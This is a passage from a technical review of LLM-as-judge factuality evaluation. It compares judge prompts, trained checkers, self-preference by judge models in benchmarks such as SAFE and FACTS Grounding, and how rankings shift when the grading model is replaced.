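| Instructions only | 84.3 | 91.3 | +7.0 |
| With worked examples | 82.9 | 90.1 | +7.2 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 84.0 | 85.7 | +1.7 |
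| Verdict, then evidence | 86.3 | 78.0 | −8.3 |
| In the role of a journalist | 75.1 | 66.3 | −8.8 |

Asking for evidence after the verdict raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.0 points but lowered GPT-4's by 13.3, so a test using only this prompt would have favored GPT-3.5. However, the sample had only 25 faithful examples, so wrongly rejecting one more of them lowers a judge's score on any single prompt by two points. When each model used its best type of prompt, GPT-4 still scored higher, with 91.3% against 86.3% for GPT-3.5.

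GPT-4 also explains errors better than GPT-3.5, a difference that verdict accuracy does not measure. Annotators read the explanations that 16 models gave for rejecting unfaithful FactCC examples. GPT-4 was one of only three models that explained the error correctly more than half the time, and GPT-3.5 was not among them. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 gave almost twice as many correct explanations as GPT-3.5, although Claude's verdicts were less accurate.

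### Small trained checkers

On AggreFact, two trained checkers beat GPT-4, which scored 73.6%. DAE, which tests the grammatical relations in a summary one by one, scored 76.0%, and QAFactEval scored 73.9%. QAFactEval works much like Fu and colleagues' question-answering procedure, but uses several small models trained for the separate steps. The question-answering approach can therefore work on older news summaries, even though it gave near-zero correlations when one general model did every step.

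These checkers did not transfer well to other kinds of text. SummaC, a checker trained to recognise whether one text follows from another, scored 96.8% on FactCC and only 58.8% on SummEdits. QAFactEval scored 74.6% on the news part of SummEdits, about the same as GPT-3.5 at 74.5%, but trailed it by 5.6 points across all ten kinds of text.

MiniCheck-FT5, the best of Tang and colleagues' checkers, did much better across different datasets. It has 770 million parameters, and GPT-4 helped write its training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, then worked them into a document. For the claim that a stadium holds 3,000 people, the document says that the stadium once held 1,500 and that a renovation doubled its capacity. A second version leaves out one of the two sentences and no longer supports the claim. The checker learns from such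 pairs to combine information from different parts of a text. Without the synthetic data, MiniCheck-FT5's average on LLM-AggreFact fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

Checking the whole benchmark cost $107 with GPT-4, $4.75 with GPT-3.5 and $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5, a small checker. MiniCheck-FT5 was about 20 times cheaper than GPT-3.5 and 5.1 points more accurate. It was 0.6 points less accurate than GPT-4. An older checker, AlignScore, was also more accurate than GPT-3.5, by 0.8 points.

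A trained checker usually returns a number, so its user must choose the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. When Tang and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each dataset, one version of SummaC rose from 62.1% to 71.3%, overtaking GPT-3.5. MiniCheck-FT5 gained only 0.4 points, so it is easier to use on new material that has no human labels for setting the threshold.

Splitting claims into smaller facts, the first step in many evaluation methods, raised GPT-4's average score only from 75.3% to 75.6% and nearly doubled the cost. It raised the score by 3.4 points on the CNN summaries, which run to several sentences, but lowered it by 2.2 points on the one-sentence XSum summaries. Tang and colleagues did not test splitting with GPT-3.5, so we cannot tell from these results whether a weaker judge benefits more.

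### Scores in 2026

LLM-AggreFact is still in use, with an eleventh dataset added. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. The top five entries are "decision models", which answer fixed questions with a probability instead of text. The leader, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, averages 79.5%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, also scores 79.5%. It combines two decision models with a general frontier model and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree.

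The four summary datasets have not changed since 2024, so their scores can be compared directly.

| Checker | CNN | XSum | MediaSum | MeetingBank | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.6 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 75.5 |
| GauntletScore | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 76.6 |

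On summaries, the best decision model of late 2026 scores only 1.9 points higher than GPT-4, less than half of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Some differences in the table are too small to trust. The CNN set has 57 unfaithful summaries, so catching four more raises a score by 3.5 points, which equals GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 there. GauntletScore's 95% interval on this set runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. The labels are public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

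Hobbs and Hinson also ran their general frontier model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims from all eleven datasets. It scored 79.6%, compared with 80.0% for the full system, a difference well within the margin of error. On the full test set, the system scored 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than its two decision models did alone.

General models now score so similarly that changing the prompt can change their ranking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,700 examples from nine of these datasets. With a plain prompt, all ten scored between 80.6% and 83.3%. A second prompt included a warning against overconfidence and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding.

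| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 81.7 | 81.3 | −0.4 |
| Warning and debate | 79.3 | 81.9 | +2.6 |
| Method effect | −2.4 | +0.6 | |

The second prompt lowered the average of the five older models by 1.8 points and raised that of the five newer ones by 0.7, so a prompt tuned on an old judge may be a poor choice for a newer one. G-Eval's probability weighting does not work at all with many newer models, because they do not return the token probabilities it needs. Claude has never returned them, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

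A newer judge can also be much stricter without being more accurate overall. Bai and colleagues asked several models to name the type of error in a text or say that it had none. GPT-4o recognised 85% of the faithful texts as error-free, while GPT-5 recognised only 41%.

Such differences matter when a factuality score is calculated from the judge's verdicts. In Hobbs and Hinson's sample, one decision model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones. The general frontier model accepted 79.7% and rejected 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies are within a point of each other, but at those rates, a system with a true factual precision of 80% would score about 78% with the decision model and 68% with the frontier model.

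## SAFE and FACTS Grounding: judges that grade models from their own developer

As with FActScore, a judge that is equally lenient or strict with every system normally preserves their ranking, but one that is more lenient with some can change it. The systems most likely to benefit are the judge model itself and other models from its developer, a tendency called self-preference. This is separate from overall leniency, since even a strict judge can accept its own claims more readily than those of other systems.

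### SAFE: GPT-3.5 ranks GPT models

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to split an answer into single facts, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, and drop those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, the model runs a fixed number of Google searches and decides whether the results support the fact.

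The score also rewards answers that contain enough information. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted the same score for their own method. If an answer has *n* facts, of which the judge accepts *S*, precision is *S*/*n*. Recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain. When *S* is no larger than *K*, the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

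$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{n+K}.$$

With 50 facts, 40 of them accepted, and *K* = 64, the score is 80/114, or 70.2%. A judge that accepts five more facts raises it to 78.9%.

Wei and colleagues used SAFE, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, to rank thirteen models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and PaLM-2 families. GPT-4 Turbo came first, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was also among the models ranked. The study did not establish whether the judge favours answers from GPT models.

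Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels only on biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-3.5 treats answers from Claude or Gemini. On about 16,000 facts from these FActScore biographies, SAFE agreed with the human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any that it and the annotators both got wrong. Some disagreements were probably unavoidable, since the annotators used Wikipedia and SAFE searched the web.

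Favouritism could also affect scores before the verdict, because the same model selects which facts to count. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's splitting and rewriting steps on GPT-4 and Claude 3, the output included "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". Their raters preferred VeriScore's claims in 334 of 360 comparisons. The researchers also found that SAFE's relevance check removes some facts worth checking. A judge that kept more easy facts from one developer's answers would raise those answers' scores even if all its verdicts were right.

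### GPT-3.5 judging its own answers

Xie and colleagues reran SAFE on GPT-4o to compare evaluation methods, so they did not test for self-preference. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) come closer to such a test in *SAGE*, although they use short answers and a different search procedure. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered questions and judged all three models' answers, with and without web search.

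On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 81% of its own answers when judging from memory and 64% when it could search. Its answers scored 63% on word overlap with the reference answers. Badshah and colleagues attribute the 81% to self-enhancement bias, but a judge that was lenient toward all answers would produce it too.

To separate self-preference from leniency, we can look at how well each judge agreed with human labels on different models' answers. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Without search, GPT-3.5's kappa was 0.23 on its own answers, 0.24 on GPT-4o-mini's and 0.20 on Gemini's. Agreement was low for all three, which looks more like leniency than self-preference.

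Gemini's results fit self-preference better. Without search, its kappa was 0.58 and 0.57 on the two GPT models' answers but only 0.26 on its own. The other two judges had only slightly lower kappas on Gemini's answers than on the rest. With search, Gemini's kappa on its own answers rose to 0.67, about the same as its 0.66 on GPT-3.5's. A model that gets a fact wrong when it answers will probably get it wrong again when it judges, unless a search result corrects it.

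*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) likewise found no significant self-preference when models worked from supplied passages, and that factual accuracy strongly affected the models' output. Both studies suggest that SAFE's searches reduce the risk of favouritism, but neither tested SAFE's own ranking.

### FACTS Grounding: three judges from three developers

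*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests for long answers, each based on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. To stop systems from scoring well with evasive answers, the benchmark also disqualifies a response if all the judges find that it fails to address the request.

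The judges were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each used whichever of seven prompts had worked best for it on human-labelled responses. With those prompts, Gemini accepted 56% of the ungrounded responses as grounded, Claude 45% and GPT-4o 32%.

A system's final score is the average over the three judges and over the public and private halves of the benchmark. Jacovi and colleagues also combined the six rankings with a Condorcet method, which places one system above another when most of the rankings do. The combined ranking exactly matched the order of the average scores.

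On the public half, the Gemini and GPT-4o judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems the same way, while the Claude judge differed from each of them on six pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when Claude judged, third when Gemini did and fourth when GPT-4o did. In four of the six pairs that Claude and GPT-4o ordered differently, the Claude judge ranked a Claude model above the other system.

Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a model whose outputs really were better would also rate them higher. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to raw score gaps and proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

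A rough alternative is to use the FACTS scores from the third developer's judge as a neutral reference. The table shows scores for the three judges' own models, averaged over both halves before any disqualifications.

| System under test | Gemini judge | GPT-4o judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.00 | 74.60 | 83.55 |
| GPT-4o | 87.35 | 73.80 | 78.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.40 | 73.25 | 84.95 |

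With Claude as the judge, Claude scores 6.65 points higher than GPT-4o. With Gemini as the neutral judge, the lead is only 1.05 points, so Claude's grading favours itself by 5.60 points. The same calculation for Claude against Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-4o as the neutral judge, gives 2.75 points. Claude's self-preference therefore averages about 4.2 points. The average is about 3.0 for GPT-4o and −1.2 for Gemini, which shows no sign of favouring itself.

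These estimates are uncertain, since each published score has a margin of error of two to three points and the neutral judge may itself be biased. But they show why leniency and self-preference need to be measured separately. GPT-4o was the harshest judge of all nine systems, including itself, yet it still seems to have favoured itself relative to its rivals.

### How much averaging removes

When one of three judges overrates its own developer's model by 4.2 points, the average rises by only 1.4, but that can still decide a close ranking. In the final table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fourth with 79.4 and GPT-4o fifth with 78.8. Gemini, the only judge from neither developer, scores GPT-4o just over a point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

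Averaging also favors developers that have a judge on the panel. If all three judges overrated their own models equally, the bias would cancel in comparisons among those models, but a system from a fourth developer would get no boost. The advantage may extend to other models in a judge's family, because *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score those models higher. The paper also found positive self-bias for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but negative self-bias for Llama 3 8B, so the size and direction of the bias have to be measured for each judge.

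### New judges in version 2

In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which had the best macro-F1 scores on 320 human-labelled responses. Version 2 keeps the same requests but slightly changes the judge prompt. From the published percentages, we can work out how many of the 320 responses each old and new judge accepted when given its own version's prompt.

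| Judge | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses accepted (of 68) | Share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 249 | 58 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 223 | 48 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 198 | 49 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 210 | 35 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 183 | 22 | 64% |

The average score on these responses is 86% with the old judges, 70% with the new judges and 79% with the human labels. Changing only the judges and prompt would therefore lower the score by about 16 points.

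Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The best system scored 83.6 in the first paper and 74.2 in the second, but the drop doesn't mean that models became less accurate. No system appears in both results tables, and Cheng and colleagues give no formula for converting old scores to new ones. The 16-point difference can't be used as a correction either, because it depends on the mix of responses in the test set.

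With two judges instead of three, each judge's self-preference has more weight, and neither judge now comes from Anthropic or xAI. Both judges rank near the top of the table, with 69.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.6 for GPT-5, compared with 62.1 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Self-preference is unlikely to explain a gap that large. GPT-5 supplies half the score, so it would have to score its own answers 15 points too high to create its lead over Claude, far more than the estimates for the first version. Some other OpenAI models also score much lower than GPT-5, with GPT-5.1 at 50.0 and o3 at 36.2.

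Cheng and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for another part of the leaderboard, which asks short factual questions. The rankings stayed the same when they added OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 as judges. In this part, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room for favouritism than checking a long response against a document.

### When a model is right to prefer itself

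A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

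When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong when a rival is right. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's in 1,000 pairs where only one answer is correct. Its own answer is correct in 960 pairs, and it picks that answer every time. If it also picks its own answer in 34 of the other 40, then 960 of its 994 choices in its own favour are correct, or 96.6%. But it picks the wrong answer in 85% of the pairs where its own answer is wrong.

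Some of those failures may have little to do with the judge preferring its own text. A judge that makes a mistake when answering a question may repeat it when grading, and might accept the same wrong answer from any source. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having the judge reason before its verdict reduced the failures, though the relative reduction was smaller on knowledge questions. More reasoning can expose a calculation error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

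In evaluations of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference that is harder to justify. It compares how each model ranks its own answer with how a panel of outside judges ranks the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so judges seem to respond mainly to the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) investigates one possible reason by recording how probable each judge finds an answer's wording, in panels where no judge scores its own output.

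### A different winner in ProactBench

*ProactBench* shows how self-preference can change which model comes first, although it measures whether a chatbot offers useful help without being asked, not factuality. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) originally used GPT-5.4 as the judge, then had judges from Anthropic and Moonshot grade the same responses from 50 conversations. They included seven systems, four of which appear below.

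| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 56.8 | 64.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 64.6 |

GPT-5.5 came first with the OpenAI judge, and Qwen3.5-397B came first with the other two. GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest score from their own developer's judge. Differences in overall leniency do not explain this, because the judges' averages over all seven systems were within about a point of each other. But the margins of error are six to seven points, so Qwen's 0.9-point lead with the Claude judge is effectively a tie.

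## Regrading the same answers with a second judge

In ProactBench, all the judges graded the same saved responses, so any change in a system's score came from the judge. Researchers have used the same design for factual questions. When a question has a known answer, the judge only has to compare the response with that answer, which is a simpler task than in most of the earlier experiments.

### Thirteen judges on trivia questions

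In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges grade nine systems' answers to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Eleven of the judges were language models, which replied "correct" or "incorrect". The other two were simple text comparisons, one accepting only an exact match with a reference answer and the other accepting any response that contained one. People also graded all the answers.

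The judges included GPT-4 Turbo but not GPT-3.5. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a similar task. Most judges agreed closely with people on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but GPT-3.5 agreed less closely on the answers of two systems, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and 0.71.

#### Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement can make a poor judge look good when most answers are correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

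$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=hj+(1-h)(1-j).$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the human and the judge agree, *h* is the share the human accepts, and *j* is the share the judge accepts. The chance level *p*ₑ is how often they would agree if each accepted answers at random at those rates.

On the 233 claims from Chern and colleagues, FacTool with GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 84.1% of the time. The humans accepted 76.0% of the claims and FacTool accepted 69.5%, so they would agree 60.1% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.60. Accepting every claim would give a kappa of 0, because actual and chance agreement would both be 76.0%.

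Thakur and colleagues first used kappa, then switched to a similar measure, Scott's pi. Kappa calculates the chance level from each grader's own acceptance rate, which reduces the penalty for a judge that accepts too much. Scott's pi uses the average of the two graders' rates. With Scott's pi, the judge that accepts everything gets −0.14, while FacTool with GPT-4 still gets 0.60 because its acceptance rate is close to the human one.

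#### High agreement, different scores

The best judges on TriviaQA were Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, both with a pi of 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo with 0.87. Human graders scored 0.96 against their own majority vote. The table covers five of the thirteen judges and shows the percentage of answers that each grader accepted.

| System under test | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Contains a reference |
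|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 90.00 | 92.25 | 96.25 | 97.25 | 70.00 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 83.75 | 82.50 | 85.00 | 90.50 | 91.50 | 68.00 |
| Llama 2 13B base | 72.75 | 71.50 | 74.25 | 80.75 | 83.25 | 60.00 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.25 | 73.00 | 74.00 | 82.50 | 85.25 | 59.50 |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75 | 69.75 | 72.25 | 80.25 | 81.75 | 57.25 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 62.50 | 60.50 | 62.00 | 72.50 | 76.00 | 50.75 |
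| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.75 | 56.50 | 60.50 | 72.00 | 76.00 | 44.00 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.50 | 59.00 | 64.75 | 74.75 | 82.75 | 46.25 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56.00 | 54.50 | 55.50 | 69.00 | 73.25 | 39.00 |
| Scott's pi | | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but most of its errors raised the systems' scores, so they did not cancel out. It overrated the nine systems by 13 points on average, and it overrated Llama 2 13B chat by 26.

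GPT-4 Turbo's scores were within 4.25 points of the human scores for every system. It scored its own answers 1.5 points lower than people did, so there is no sign of self-preference here. Its main weakness was in grading vague answers. Among the wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, it rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. The human graders were told to mark vague answers as wrong, but the judges' main prompt did not mention this rule, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions rather than the judge's ability.

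### How a weak judge can rank systems well

Some weak judges agree less with people on individual answers but still rank the systems in nearly the same order as people do. Thakur and colleagues report a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.99 for the "contains" test and 0.98 for both Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 70B, which tied for the highest pi, got 0.94.

These correlations are averages over five random selections of six systems, so small differences between them mean little. Out of 36 pairs of systems, the "contains" test puts one in the wrong order, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B two each, and Mistral 7B three. A weak judge can therefore do about as well as a strong one here, but Mistral 7B is not clearly better than the large Llama models. Some of the pairs are also too close for their order to matter. For example, people put Llama 2 13B base ahead of Llama 2 70B chat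 by half a point, or two questions.

Weak judges can rank systems well because many of their errors affect all the systems in a similar way. Thakur and colleagues model a judge as giving the right verdict with probability *P* and otherwise guessing, usually that the answer is correct. *P* is the same quantity as *t* − *f* in the FActScore section. It is 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.70 for Mistral 7B, so either judge would keep the systems in the right order if its error rates were the same for every system.

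The error rates were different for Llama 2 13B chat. Mistral 7B overrated this system by 18.25 points, but it overrated Llama 2 7B base by 10.00. The difference of 8.25 points was larger than the true gap of 6.00 between the two systems, so Mistral 7B ranked them in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 70B made the same mistake. It overrated Llama 2 13B chat by 8.25 points, although it was within 1.75 points of the human score for each of the other eight systems.

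This system probably wrote its answers in an unusual form, since only one of its 400 answers exactly matched a reference answer. A judge whose grades closely agree with people's on average can still often misgrade a single system's answers.

The "contains" test has a different bias, because it rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. It underrated GPT-4 Turbo by 21.5 points, and the model's lead over Llama 2 70B base shrank from 7.75 points to 2 as a result. GPT-4 Turbo stayed first, but a slightly larger penalty would have dropped it from first place, and the exact-match test ranked it third.

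### Five training methods with one judge

The nine systems on TriviaQA spanned 35 points, which made them fairly easy to rank. The differences are much smaller in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which compares five methods of training a language model to make fewer false statements: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. Readers could not compare the gains published in the methods' original papers, because those papers used different base models, training data, test questions, judges and metrics.

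Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o graded the short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. For long answers, VeriScore extracted the claims, and a single verifier checked each one against ten web search results.

No method clearly beat the untrained model. Only two of the long-form gains were statistically significant. One was an artefact of FAITH's short answers, which averaged three words even when the prompt asked for a biography. The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1@K on biographies, measured after irrelevant claims were removed.

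These results are weak evidence about what the methods could do at full scale, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, used small adapters instead of updating the whole model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training steps. They do show that the published gains are hard to reproduce with limited compute and the same evaluation for every method.

#### Replacing GPT-4o

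Amatya and colleagues then had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b regrade the short answers. This changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of answers graded correct.

| Training method | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 46.6 | +5.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 47.1 | +4.7 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 46.9 | +3.4 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 45.9 | +5.6 |
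| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 29.4 | +6.3 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 18.6 | +1.6 |

FactGRPO and FAITH both scored well below the untrained model with either judge. FactGRPO scored 18.5 points lower with GPT-4o and 17.2 lower with gpt-oss-120b, while FAITH scored 24.6 and 28.0 points lower, respectively. The effect of switching judges differed by less than five points between methods, far too little to eliminate these losses.

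The top three scored closely enough that their order changed with the judge. FactAlign led FLAME by 1.1 points with GPT-4o and trailed it by 0.2 with gpt-oss-120b. Neither method was significantly better than the untrained model, so the change in order means little.

A third of the labels can change while accuracy moves by only a few points, because some changes cancel out and others don't affect accuracy. The judges could label an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a change from incorrect to not attempted leaves accuracy the same. We can work out from the published scores that gpt-oss-120b marked about 16% of FAITH's answers as not attempted, compared with 3% for GPT-4o.

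Missing grades also account for part of the difference between the judges' scores. The second judge left up to 58 of the 817 answers ungraded, and its percentages exclude them. If all 58 came from the untrained model and counted as incorrect, that model's score would fall from 46.6% to 43.3%.

On SimpleQA, switching the judge changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points for any method. SimpleQA asks for specific facts, such as a name or a date, and a judge can usually match these to the reference answer without much interpretation.

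#### Evidence and relevance

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the judge, the source of evidence, and the rule for combining claims into a score each affected results more than any training method did. This is true of the gains from training, but the two large losses on TruthfulQA were much bigger than the effect of changing the judge.

The source of evidence mattered most for long answers. When the verifier used the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The other systems that wrote long answers also lost about 20 percentage points. With web search, all of these systems except KnowRL scored within 1.3 points of the untrained model. FLAME and FactGRPO scored below the untrained model with web search but above it with the Wikipedia article.

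Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. Irrelevant claims can receive credit when a model has no information about the subject. For example, a model trained with FactGRPO was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted those explanations as supported claims.

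Amatya and colleagues replaced the judge only for short answers, so we can't directly compare these effects with a judge effect on long ones. However, they had two people check 300 claims. VeriScore matched the two people on 84% of the claims they agreed on, with a kappa of 0.65. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low.

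### FLAME and the retired judge

FLAME's original paper reported that its training made answers more factual without making them less helpful. The paper measured helpfulness by having gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI has since retired, compare FLAME's answers with those of a model given standard training. The judge chose FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time.

Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on the original base model, Llama 2 70B, and used gpt-4-turbo as the judge. FLAME won only 37.7% of the comparisons. It still improved factuality, but by 2.6 points on biographies instead of 5.6.

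We cannot tell how much of the 13.5-point drop in the win rate came from the judge. FLAME's developers had not released their code, reward models or trained checkpoints, so Amatya and colleagues had to rebuild the training data and substitute other reward models. They also trained each version only once. The new model may be less helpful than the original, or the new judge may judge the same answers differently.

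Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges and found that neighbouring releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 points on sets of paired answers. If the two GPT-4 versions were that similar, the change of judge probably wouldn't explain most of FLAME's drop. But two judges with the same overall accuracy can still prefer different styles of answer.

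To explain the whole drop, gpt-4-turbo would have had to change a net 109 of the 805 comparisons from wins to losses for FLAME. Grading the original FLAME model's answers with gpt-4-turbo would show whether it did, but outsiders cannot generate those answers without the checkpoint.

The comparison between FLAME and standard training in the new experiment is still fair, because the same judge graded both models' answers. gpt-4-turbo judged this version of FLAME to be less helpful.

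### Ranking methods that predict errors

A change of judge can also affect research on detecting errors without a judge. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators. These methods use signs that the model was unsure, such as low probabilities for its words or disagreement between repeated answers, to predict whether an answer is wrong. The researchers checked those predictions against a judge's labels of which answers were wrong.

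Agnimo and colleagues regraded the same answers to three sets of questions, replacing the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with Qwen2.5 72B and leaving the uncertainty scores unchanged. They ranked the uncertainty estimators by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the nine combinations of question set and answering model, the correlation between the two judges' rankings ranged from 0.906 to 0.995.

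The judges agreed much less about individual answers. In one test of long answers, an answer counted as an error if its F1@32 was below 0.5. The judges gave the same label to only 71.86% of Mistral 7B's answers. The Llama judge labelled 1,785 of the 1,997 answers as errors, so much of that agreement could occur by chance. From these figures, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be at most about 0.32.

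#### Why the ranking held

Agnimo and colleagues say the rankings stayed stable because the judges still put the answers in a similar order of quality. The correlations between the judges' quality scores fit this explanation well for the two Llama 2 models (0.936 and 0.930) but poorly for Mistral 7B (0.431).

Another possible explanation is that the disagreements had little to do with the uncertainty scores. Suppose the first judge labelled as errors a share *p* of the answers that the second judge calls errors, and a share *q* of those that the second judge calls acceptable. If the disagreements are unrelated to an estimator's scores, its AUROC changes from *A* to *A*′ as follows:

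$$A'-0.5=(p-q)(A-0.5).$$

The factor *p* − *q* is the same for every estimator. As long as it is positive, changing the judge brings all the AUROCs closer to 0.5 but keeps their order.

For Mistral 7B, suppose Qwen was the more lenient judge in all 562 disagreements. Then *p* is 1, *q* is 562/774, and the factor is 0.27. An AUROC of 0.68 would drop to 0.55, and one of 0.52 to 0.51. The better estimator would still rank first, but it would look much less useful. Agnimo and colleagues did not test whether the disagreements were unrelated to uncertainty, so this is only a possible explanation.

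The ranking could change if the judges disagreed mainly about a certain kind of answer. For example, if one judge graded long answers more harshly, estimators that assign high uncertainty to long answers would score better with that judge.

The test set affected the ranking of estimators more than the judge did. For a fixed answering model, the rankings on different sets had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.09 to 0.13. Tau and the rank correlations above use different scales, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

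#### The answering models changed places

If we rank the answering models instead of the estimators, changing the judge reverses the order of two models in the same experiment. On short questions about Wikipedia, the Llama judge marked 13.8% of Mistral 7B's answers correct and 13.1% of Llama 2 13B's. With the Qwen judge, Llama 2 13B moved ahead, scoring 16.0% to Mistral 7B's 14.7%.

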